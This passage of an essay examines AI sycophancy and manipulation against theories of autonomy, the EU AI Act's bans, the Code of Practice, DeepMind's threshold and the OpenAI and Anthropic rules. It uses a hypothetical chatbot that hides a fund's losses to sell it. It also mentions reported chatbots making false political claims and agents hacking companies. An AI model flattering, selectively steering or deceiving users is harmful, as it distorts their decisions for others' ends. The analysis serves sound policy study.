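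Tarsney's better-informed user avoids some of these problems, because researchers can supply the missing facts without waiting for something to go wrong. His standard works less well for personal relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for harm. If Dana asks a chatbot whether she was unfair to her sister, she most needs to hear her sister's side. That is not on the public internet, so Tarsney does not count it as available information. An examiner could extend the standard to include it, but would need the sister's cooperation.

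Relational accounts explain the pattern best. A chatbot that always agrees with Dana can make other people seem like hard work, and they are the ones most likely to tell her she is wrong. This would matter to Westlund because Dana would get less practice answering critics. Oshana would object to the company's growing power over her. But both would have to allow for ordinary cases in which people sensibly let someone else decide.

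### Wanting to defer

Perhaps users rate these conversations highly because they want to hand over some decisions, and are right to. Sharma and colleagues themselves suggest that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A recently bereaved person may not want help clarifying their values before choosing a funeral director. Sharma and colleagues also warn that in an acute crisis, concern for a user's empowerment could delay urgent help. Some people want comfort more than advice. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives, so it seems presumptuous to tell them they chose wrongly.

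This is a good reply to anyone who would treat every case of dependence as harm, but a much less convincing defence of flattery. People who defer to an adviser want the adviser's judgement, but a sycophantic chatbot returns their own judgement with apparent outside support. Someone who knowingly asks for comfort does not mistake this for independent judgement, but other users can, and the stronger effects among people who thought the adviser objective suggest that the mistake matters.

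A relational test could accept deference if the user knows what kind of adviser the chatbot is and whose interests it serves, if its advice does not just follow the user's wishes, and if the user can take the decision back. One of the reports Yang collected comes close to meeting these conditions. A programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused because of the earlier rule, and the programmer was delighted. The programmer had made the rule and could presumably have cancelled it. Dana never agreed to an adviser that favours one fund, so her trust in version C does not meet the conditions, however happily she gives it.

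### A year with a more candid companion

None of these experiments lasted longer than three weeks. In a year-long study, researchers could recruit people who already use a companion chatbot and randomly switch half of them to a version that is equally warm but tells them when it disagrees. No participant would get more flattery than they already do. The researchers would collect ratings throughout and keep in touch with people who quit, because those who dislike candour would probably leave first.

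At the end, they would ask everyone, whether or not they had complained, about the important decisions they had discussed with the chatbot. They would then supply the facts the chatbot had left out, add the other person's account if that person agreed, and ask again. Bad luck should affect both groups about equally, so a clear difference in regret would probably be due to the chatbot. If 15% of people with the usual version regretted a decision and 10% of the others did, detecting the difference would take about 700 people in each group.

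Suppose people with the usual version gave it higher ratings all year but regretted more of their decisions once better informed. Immediate approval would then be a poor guide even to what users want. If both groups regretted their decisions equally often once better informed, the case for letting people defer would be much stronger.

The hardest result to interpret would be a group of users who remain happy with the chatbot after learning everything but no longer ask anyone else for advice. Frankfurt would probably regard their decisions as their own, whereas Oshana would still object to the company's power over these users. The study could show how common such users are, but not whether Frankfurt or Oshana is right about them.

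## Which tests laws and AI developers already use

Lawmakers and AI developers have had to write rules on manipulation while philosophers still disagree about autonomy. The most detailed legal rule is in the European Union's AI Act, which has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also written rules. Most of these rules contain parts of several theories of autonomy, and none follows a single theory.

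### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act sets four conditions, and an authority has to establish all of them:

1. Someone placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
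4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give the fullest interpretation of these conditions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Paul, Weiss expects authorities and courts to find the guidelines persuasive (*European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*).

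The Commission's original proposal for the Act covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament pressed for the other two kinds, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The standard subliminal case is an image that flashes by too quickly to notice, which bypasses a person's judgement in much the way that concerns Mele. The Commission's examples also include "misdirection", where a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. That is a broad use of "subliminal", and it might cover version B of Dana's conversation, in which the chatbot talked about house prices instead of the fund's bad year.

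The Commission reads "purposefully" as covering any technique that objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if nobody intends the manipulation. Citing Carroll and colleagues, it notes that a system might have learned the technique from training data full of manipulation. Incidental manipulation does not count if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Pepp and colleagues also exclude accidental influence, but they would do so whatever precautions the provider had taken.

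The influence does not have to be hidden either. The ban can apply when people know that a system is trying to influence them but cannot resist it. Accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence have difficulty explaining open guilt-tripping, and the Act avoids this problem.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot that makes things up by accident may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. It is unclear how this applies to the political chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Those chatbots made many false claims, although nobody had told most of them to lie.

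The third condition is the closest to Tarsney's standard. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the relevant information, including the options and their risks and benefits. Tarsney's standard is more demanding because it would have people see all the relevant information that is publicly available. But the Commission also wants people to understand how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour, which may not be public.

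Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that the system targets. If the manipulation is too personalised for an average to be useful, they can consider a particular individual instead. They do not have to wait until anyone's behaviour has changed, because the technique only has to be capable of changing it.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their particular social or economic circumstances. It again requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. But an authority does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because the Act presumes that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

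This part of the ban is the closest to a relational account because it considers people's circumstances as well as the message they receive. But it does so by listing groups, the method Xu and colleagues rejected. The Commission thinks it covers extreme poverty and may cover temporary unemployment, but does not cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. An authority acting against a chatbot for exploiting lonely users would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

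Article 5(1)(b) would probably not protect Dana in any version. Her fear of never affording a home is common among all sorts of people, and her attachment to the chatbot in version C is not a matter of age, disability or economic situation.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, but did not change the two bans on manipulation.

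Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office checks AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities check most others. If the company behind Dana's fund had built its chatbot on another firm's model, her case would go to a national authority. Some countries were slow to prepare. Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese news outlet Yicai that by March only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for market surveillance, although the deadline had been the previous August.

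Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, but Dana has no such grounds because she does not know about the company's instruction.

The first reported enforcement steps show little about how authorities will apply the bans on manipulation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over AI agents that hacked other companies rather than manipulation.

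### The Code of Practice and DeepMind's threshold

The Act also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Makers of the most advanced models must address several large-scale risks, which the Commission says include harmful manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help meet these duties.

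The Code addresses the risk that models could strategically distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or people with great power. A company that signs it assesses this risk in its own models, decides whether it is acceptable, and reports to the AI Office. Akbulut and colleagues observe that both the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. In that respect the Code resembles Tarsney's test, but it applies to a whole population and leaves out his comparison with people's informed views. A case involving one saver and one fund would be far too small for the Code to cover.

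Google DeepMind uses a similar threshold. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would call for extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if people could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. DeepMind tests its own models against this threshold, and the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues expand on results it had published for Gemini 3 Pro under the framework.

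This threshold measures what a model could do, not whether it has harmed anyone's autonomy. A model that could manipulate people very effectively would reach it even if it never manipulated anyone, while one that slightly misled millions of savers every week might not. The threshold is reasonable for deciding how carefully to guard a model, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular conversation was manipulative.

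### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are closer to the reasons-based accounts, because both describe how a model should treat the person it is talking to. The companies use these documents in training and largely judge for themselves how well their models comply.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Steering includes psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts. The phrase "of its own" could matter in Dana's case, since the agenda belongs to the company selling the fund. But a separate honesty rule treats deliberately withholding information as misleading if the information would materially change the user's understanding. The fund's loss of a third of its value in one year seems to be information of that kind.

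Under Anthropic's constitution, published in its current style in January 2026, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should not create false impressions through true statements or selective emphasis. Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what it does but may not use it against their users. The constitution also permits people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, a test close to Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories of autonomy.

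The constitution also includes advice that is much easier to remember: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is like Christman's test, except that the influencer applies it, not the person influenced, and does so in advance.

### Version B under the AI Act

Suppose Dana has €1,000 and lives in Ireland, where the AI Act applies. The first condition is easy to establish because the company is using an AI system. The second is probably met too, even though the chatbot told her nothing false. The European Commission takes guidance from consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions.

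The third condition depends on what Dana would have done if the chatbot had told her about the bad year. Neither she nor an authority can know this for certain. A company could find out what customers in general would have done by assigning them at random to slanted and balanced chats. Suppose each group had 1,000 people, and 600 bought the fund after the slanted chat and 400 after the balanced one. At least 200 of the 600 would have bought it because of the slant, although nobody could say whether Dana was among them. This should be enough for an authority, which only has to show that the technique is capable of changing decisions. Without such a comparison, the authority would have to estimate the effect from general research on persuasion.

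The fourth condition, significant harm, is harder still. Dana would lose about €333 if the fund repeated its worst year. The Commission's criteria for significant harm include how severe and lasting it is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects. If 200,000 customers each lost €333, they would lose about €67 million in total. But the Commission also says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case, and a €333 loss might not be.

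The fund has a higher expected return than the safer options, so the average customer might end up richer because they were misled. The people most at risk are those who need their money soon and have to sell after a bad year. To decide whether significant harm was likely, an authority would need to know how many customers were in that position and how they would have fared with balanced advice, and nobody has measured either in Dana's case.

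Consumer law may be more useful to her. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading sales practices, requires only that a practice is likely to make the average consumer make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. It does not require significant harm. The randomised comparison would be good evidence of such an effect, whatever happened to the fund.

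### Version B under the disclosure rule

Suppose Dana's chatbot runs on Claude, so the advice about disclosure applies. An honest account of the conversation would be something like "I mentioned the figures that suited your worry about housing and left out the worst year, because this company wants to sell you the fund." It is hard to imagine an adviser saying this comfortably. Applying the advice doesn't require deciding whether the fund is a good investment or finding evidence of a loss, so it leads to what seems the right verdict much faster than the AI Act does.

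But the verdict depends on the model's comfort, and there is no accepted way to measure that or even to establish that a model has any. A model whose training had rewarded sales might produce the same pitch and readily describe it as helpful personalisation. An examiner could ask the chatbot 100 times why it recommended the fund and count how often it mentioned the company's instruction. This would be a useful measure of its candour when questioned, but it would not show whether the model had applied the rule before it replied to Dana.

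Comfort is an imperfect guide even in people. The father who openly makes his daughter feel guilty about her trip to New York has nothing to disclose. A tactful friend might be embarrassed to explain why they chose a gentle phrase, even though choosing it wasn't wrong. The rule is probably best as advice to a well-meaning adviser, who can use it to notice when something is wrong. Asking the users would be a better outside check, with the controls that the disclosure test needs.

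### Manipulation that does no harm

The Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot shows how the AI Act differs from most theories of autonomy. The chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. They suffer some discomfort, but their health improves, so the Act's ban does not apply. On Mele's account, the chatbot would still have bypassed their judgement. Klenk would object that it did not show them any reason to quit. Akbulut and colleagues would also object, because they count all manipulation as process harm. Frankfurt and Tarsney might object less if the smoker wanted to quit, or would want to on informed reflection.

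In a second example from the guidelines, an app uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language, and its users know this and have freely agreed to it. The Commission concludes from this consent that the app is not manipulative at all. That makes the smoking example look odd, because there the Commission does not mention consent and relies on the benefit to health.

There is a good case for the harm threshold. A fine of 7% of turnover is severe, so the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Manipulation is also common in ordinary commerce on some definitions, including Klenk's, and few people would want regulators to pursue all of it. Someone can accept that manipulation wrongs people even when it doesn't harm them and still think the state should reserve its heaviest penalties for cases with serious consequences.

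But the Commission justifies the bans on grounds of autonomy and dignity, and objects to systems that reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". The company in version B has treated Dana this way whether the fund rises or falls. If harm decides whether the ban applies, it could apply to one customer and not to another who had the same conversation, because one of them had more savings.

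Consumer law covers some of what the AI Act leaves out, but only when a trader is dealing with a consumer. Political influence is more likely to fall outside both. A chatbot that misled a voter about a rent freeze would not be selling anything, and one changed opinion is hardly a significant harm to the voter. Akbulut and colleagues give three reasons for studying effects well below the Act's threshold: small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society, manipulation can do many kinds of harm, and experimenters cannot ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers. The last reason is a problem for regulators, because it rules out experiments that produce the level of harm the Act covers.

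The July 2026 amendment shows that the EU can use a different test. Its ban on sexual images, in force since 2 December, depends on whether the person depicted gave explicit consent, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. An authority does not have to prove that a particular image caused significant harm, although lawmakers justified the ban partly by the serious harm such images do.

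A similar rule for manipulation would be harder to write. People can say whether they agreed to a picture, but nobody asks permission before each argument, and most of us would find it tiresome if they did. Lawmakers could instead require consent only for particular practices, such as subliminal techniques or a hidden instruction to favour a product. Dana could then refuse advice from a chatbot that a company had instructed to sell her a fund, without anyone having to work out what the fund had cost her.
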